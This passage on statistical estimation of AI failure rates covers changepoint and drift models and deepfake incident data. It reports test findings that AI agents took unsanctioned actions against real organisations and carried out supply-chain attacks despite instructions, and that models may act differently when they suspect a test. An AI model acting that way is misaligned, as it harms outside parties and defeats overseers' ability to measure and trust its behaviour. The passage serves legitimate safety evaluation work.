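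Researchers can also rerun old models on the current test. A stored model does not change over time, so any difference in results comes from the models and not from when they were tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this with a simulated company network. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A change in the test cannot explain that gap, but any difference between the models could.

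Rerunning older models on the current tests is much better than relying on their published scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change. Reruns can also mislead if the test questions were chosen because earlier models failed them. One of OpenAI's tests uses prompts that automated attackers wrote to get past earlier models' refusals. Those models were bound to do badly on it, so part of a new model's lead may come from how OpenAI chose the prompts.

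A third comparison uses safeguards that reach different users on different dates. Suppose one region gets a new filter in March and another gets it in June. Between those dates, the failure rate falls from 20 to 12 per million queries (40%) in the first region and from 30 to 27 (10%) in the second. The filter's estimated effect is 0.6/0.9 = 0.67, a cut of one third. If attackers move to the unprotected region in response, this estimate overstates the benefit.

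### Breaks and drift

Some changes have no recorded date. A changepoint model assumes that the failure rate shifts abruptly at one or more unknown dates and tries to locate them. Extra breaks always improve the fit, so the analyst charges a penalty for each. PELT, the algorithm that Abraham and colleagues use, minimises

misfit within segments + ρ × number of changepoints,

where ρ is the penalty. Suppose eight months of equal exposure have 10, 12, 9, 11, 20, 18, 22 and 19 failures. A break after the fourth month raises the Poisson log-likelihood by 5.7. An analyst who charges 3 per break on that scale keeps it, and one who charges 6 does not.

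A gradual change can also produce a detected break. If a rate rises in a straight line, a single step in the middle accounts for 75% of its variation, so a model made of level segments will often place a break there.

State-space models let the rate drift instead. They have one equation for the hidden log rate θ and one for the failures it produces:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + wₜ, and expected failures in month t = Nₜ × exp(θₜ),

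where Nₜ is exposure and wₜ is a random change with standard deviation σ. (In a hidden Markov model, a close relative, the rate jumps between a fixed number of levels.)

Suppose last month's estimate was 20 failures per million queries, with a standard error of 0.2 on the log scale, and σ is 0.1. Drift raises the variance to 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. The new month has 25 failures, a rate of 30 per million, and its log rate has a variance of about 1/25 = 0.04. The estimate moves 0.05/(0.05 + 0.04) = 56% of the way from the old rate to the new one on the log scale, to 25 per million. If every month has about 25 failures, each month's data eventually get 61% of the weight of the next month's, and data from six months ago get 5% of the weight of the latest data.

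Drift also limits how precise a forecast can be. Even if a developer knew this month's rate exactly, the forecast of the log rate a year ahead would have a standard deviation of 0.1 × √12 = 0.35, so the 95% interval would run from half the current rate to double. A changepoint model that assumes no further breaks would forecast the current level without widening the interval, which is reasonable only if the analyst has grounds to think the breaks are over.

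### The deepfake series

Abraham and colleagues apply a changepoint model to deepfake incidents. Unlike self-driving crashes, these have no mandatory record to check against. They use 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated March 2017 to September 2025. Their proxy for exposure is the number of stars (a kind of bookmark) given to eight repositories of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each star loses half its weight every 24 months.

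They fit an overdispersed count model with this index as the offset and Google searches for "deepfake" as a covariate, then run PELT on the residuals. PELT finds two breaks. The first separates two periods that both count as dormant. The second, in March 2022, starts a 43-month period in which the signal stays 0.43 standard deviations above its average, although raw counts remained near zero until 2023.

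Abraham and colleagues run sensitivity tests with half-lives of 6, 12 and 24 months, four levels of overdispersion, penalties from 3.0 to 7.5 and a range of thresholds for calling a period dormant. They find the same move from a low level to a persistently higher one each time. The pattern therefore does not depend on one setting, but the tests cannot establish what it means because every version uses the same incident reports and the same kind of exposure index.

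The rise in the rate may mean that each use became more harmful, for instance if fakes became convincing enough to fool more people. Use could also have grown faster than stars, since the index doesn't count people who make deepfakes with a commercial app. The index also gives less weight to older stars, which can itself produce a rise. If a repository stops gaining stars, its index falls by 29% a year, so a constant number of incidents would look like a rate growing by 41% a year. Journalists and contributors to the database may also have become more likely to record a deepfake. Using search data to adjust for public attention is only a rough correction, and it may adjust too much, since a serious incident makes people search.

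Abraham and colleagues say that their output describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk per use, and the data support no stronger claim. They link the break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appear to date from 2023, which would be too late to explain it. Their label for the later period, "endemic unmitigated", is also partly a judgement. Under their six-phase rules the period counts as mitigated, but they override this because no intervention has been shown to work.

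Other data could narrow the possibilities. If contributors started recording more incidents of every kind, the counts for unrelated kinds in the same database should jump at about the same date. Download and subscription figures would help show whether use grew faster than the number of stars. To find out whether deepfakes became more harmful on average, someone would have to follow a sample of attempts, including those that fooled nobody.

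### From test rates to ordinary use

Conditions also differ between a test and a deployment, sometimes far more than they differ from one year to the next. In July 2026, AISI gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge with access to the live internet. The developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity, were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action directed at real people or organisations. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused harm.

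A simulated version followed in September. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, measured how often models would tamper with outside software to solve a challenge. They ran 90 scenarios five times each, again with the classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. However, GPT-5.5 faced only some of the scenarios.

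The intervals below treat runs as independent.

| Test and model | Runs with the behaviour | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |
| July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| July, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| July, the other five | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| September, GPT-6 Astra | About 450 runs in total | 29.2% | 25% to 34% |
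| September, GPT-5.6 Sol | About 450 runs in total | 6.3% | 4% to 9% |

Some agents in the July runs built on what an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent and their intervals are too narrow by an unknown amount. The pooled 8.2% also depends on how many of the runs used Mythos 5. For September, even in the worst case, where all five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the intervals would be 21% to 39% for Astra and 3% to 13% for Sol, so chance does not explain the difference between the two.

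It would still be wrong to multiply 29.2% by the number of times people use Astra. To forecast failures in service, the developer needs

N × q × p × s,

where N is the number of agent runs, q is the share of runs with conditions like the test's, p is the chance of the behaviour in those conditions and s is the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. AISI estimated p. For 10 million runs, simple multiplication gives 2.9 million attacks. If 1 run in 100,000 resembles the test and safeguards miss 5% of attempts, the forecast is 1.5. If 1 in 1,000 does and they miss half, it is 1,460. The test says nothing about q or s, and these invented values alone move the answer a thousandfold.

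The value of p also depends on the instructions, so it is not a fixed property of the model. On ten scenarios chosen because Astra had misbehaved most in them, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs. After Souly and colleagues added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49. Some runs ended because the budget ran out, so longer runs might have given higher rates.

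Even the ranking of the two models can reverse from one test to another. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's rate was therefore 0.47 times Sol's on OpenAI's tasks, with a 95% interval of about 0.31 to 0.70, but 4.6 times Sol's on AISI's. The two tests count different failures in different work. OpenAI's is more relevant to a buyer who wants an agent for routine coding, and AISI's to someone planning to leave an agent alone with a nearly impossible task.

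Models may also behave differently because they notice the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, ran eight models on 100 such scenarios. Across OpenAI's releases, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for Sol and 32% for Astra. Across Anthropic's, it rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then dropped to 1% or less for three later models. The failure rate appears to rise and then fall, with every model facing the same test.

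The later Anthropic models, however, were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Suppose a model attacks in 60% of runs when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If the share of runs in which it suspects a test rises from 2% to 90%, the measured rate falls from 59% to 6%, with no change in what it would do unobserved. Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and may have attacked more freely because of that, which would raise the measured rate. Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim to know how much of either trend comes from awareness.

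### When failures prompt a response

When people notice a failure, their response usually changes the failure rate. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the July alert, and has since been restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and checking that its tasks are solvable. Repeating the 122 runs today would therefore measure a different system. After an incident of its own, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new safeguards until the work complied.

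Forecasters therefore have to state what response to failures they assume. Suppose a developer expects 4 failures per million sessions over 10 million sessions, which gives a forecast of 40 failures if nobody reacts. If the developer instead pauses the service at the tenth failure, the pause will come after about 2.5 million sessions and the final count will be 10.

Pausing also biases the estimate. If observation always stops at the k-th failure, dividing k by the exposure so far overstates the rate by a factor of k/(k − 1) on average, or by 11% for ten failures and 50% for three. Dividing k − 1 by the exposure instead removes this bias when k is at least 2.

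Patches tend to look more effective than they are, because developers issue them after bad months. If a system averages 4 failures a month and nothing about it changes, the occasional months with 8 or more will average 8.7. A useless patch after each of those months would appear to cut failures by 54%. Similarly, Abraham and colleagues found that the deepfake signal fell sharply after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. The fall was statistically significant, but it could have happened because the policy worked or because the change followed a peak. Introducing a patch for a random half of users first would avoid this problem.

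### When to refit, discount or withhold

The analyst should refit the failure-rate model after any known change to the AI model, its tools, its safeguards, the grader or the definition of a failure, and when a large new group of users arrives. Unannounced changes have to be detected from the failure counts. If the forecast is 20 failures a month, a count outside 12 to 29 is unusual for a single month, but a year of monthly checks would produce at least one false alarm 41% of the time. Widening the range to 9 to 34 lowers that to 4%. These limits are for Poisson counts and should be wider if failures cluster.

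After a change, old data can still be useful at a reduced weight w:

rate = (new failures + w × old failures) / (new exposure + w × old exposure).

With 60 failures in 3 million old sessions and 8 in 1 million new ones, the estimated failure rate is 17 per million if the weight on the old sessions, w, is 1, 12.5 if w is 0.2, and 8 if w is 0. At the old rate, we would expect 20 failures in the new sessions and would see 8 or fewer only 0.2% of the time, so w should be close to zero. In less clear cases, the analyst can choose the weight that would have given the best predictions after earlier changes, and should choose it before seeing which weight makes the product look safer. If a change probably moved the overall failure rate but not the effect of a factor such as task length, it is better to keep the old data at full weight and add a step to the model at the date of the change.

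A developer should not publish a forecast when explanations that the data cannot separate lead to different decisions, as with the three accounts of models A to D and a plan to use 100 times the compute. It should also withhold a forecast that depends on a factor nobody has measured, such as how often ordinary work resembles AISI's test. Mengesha and colleagues add that a trend needs to be at least as large as its uncertainty before anyone classifies it. The developer can still publish the rate it measured, with the model version, the date, the safeguards and the kind of task, and a separate forecast for each assumption it cannot test.
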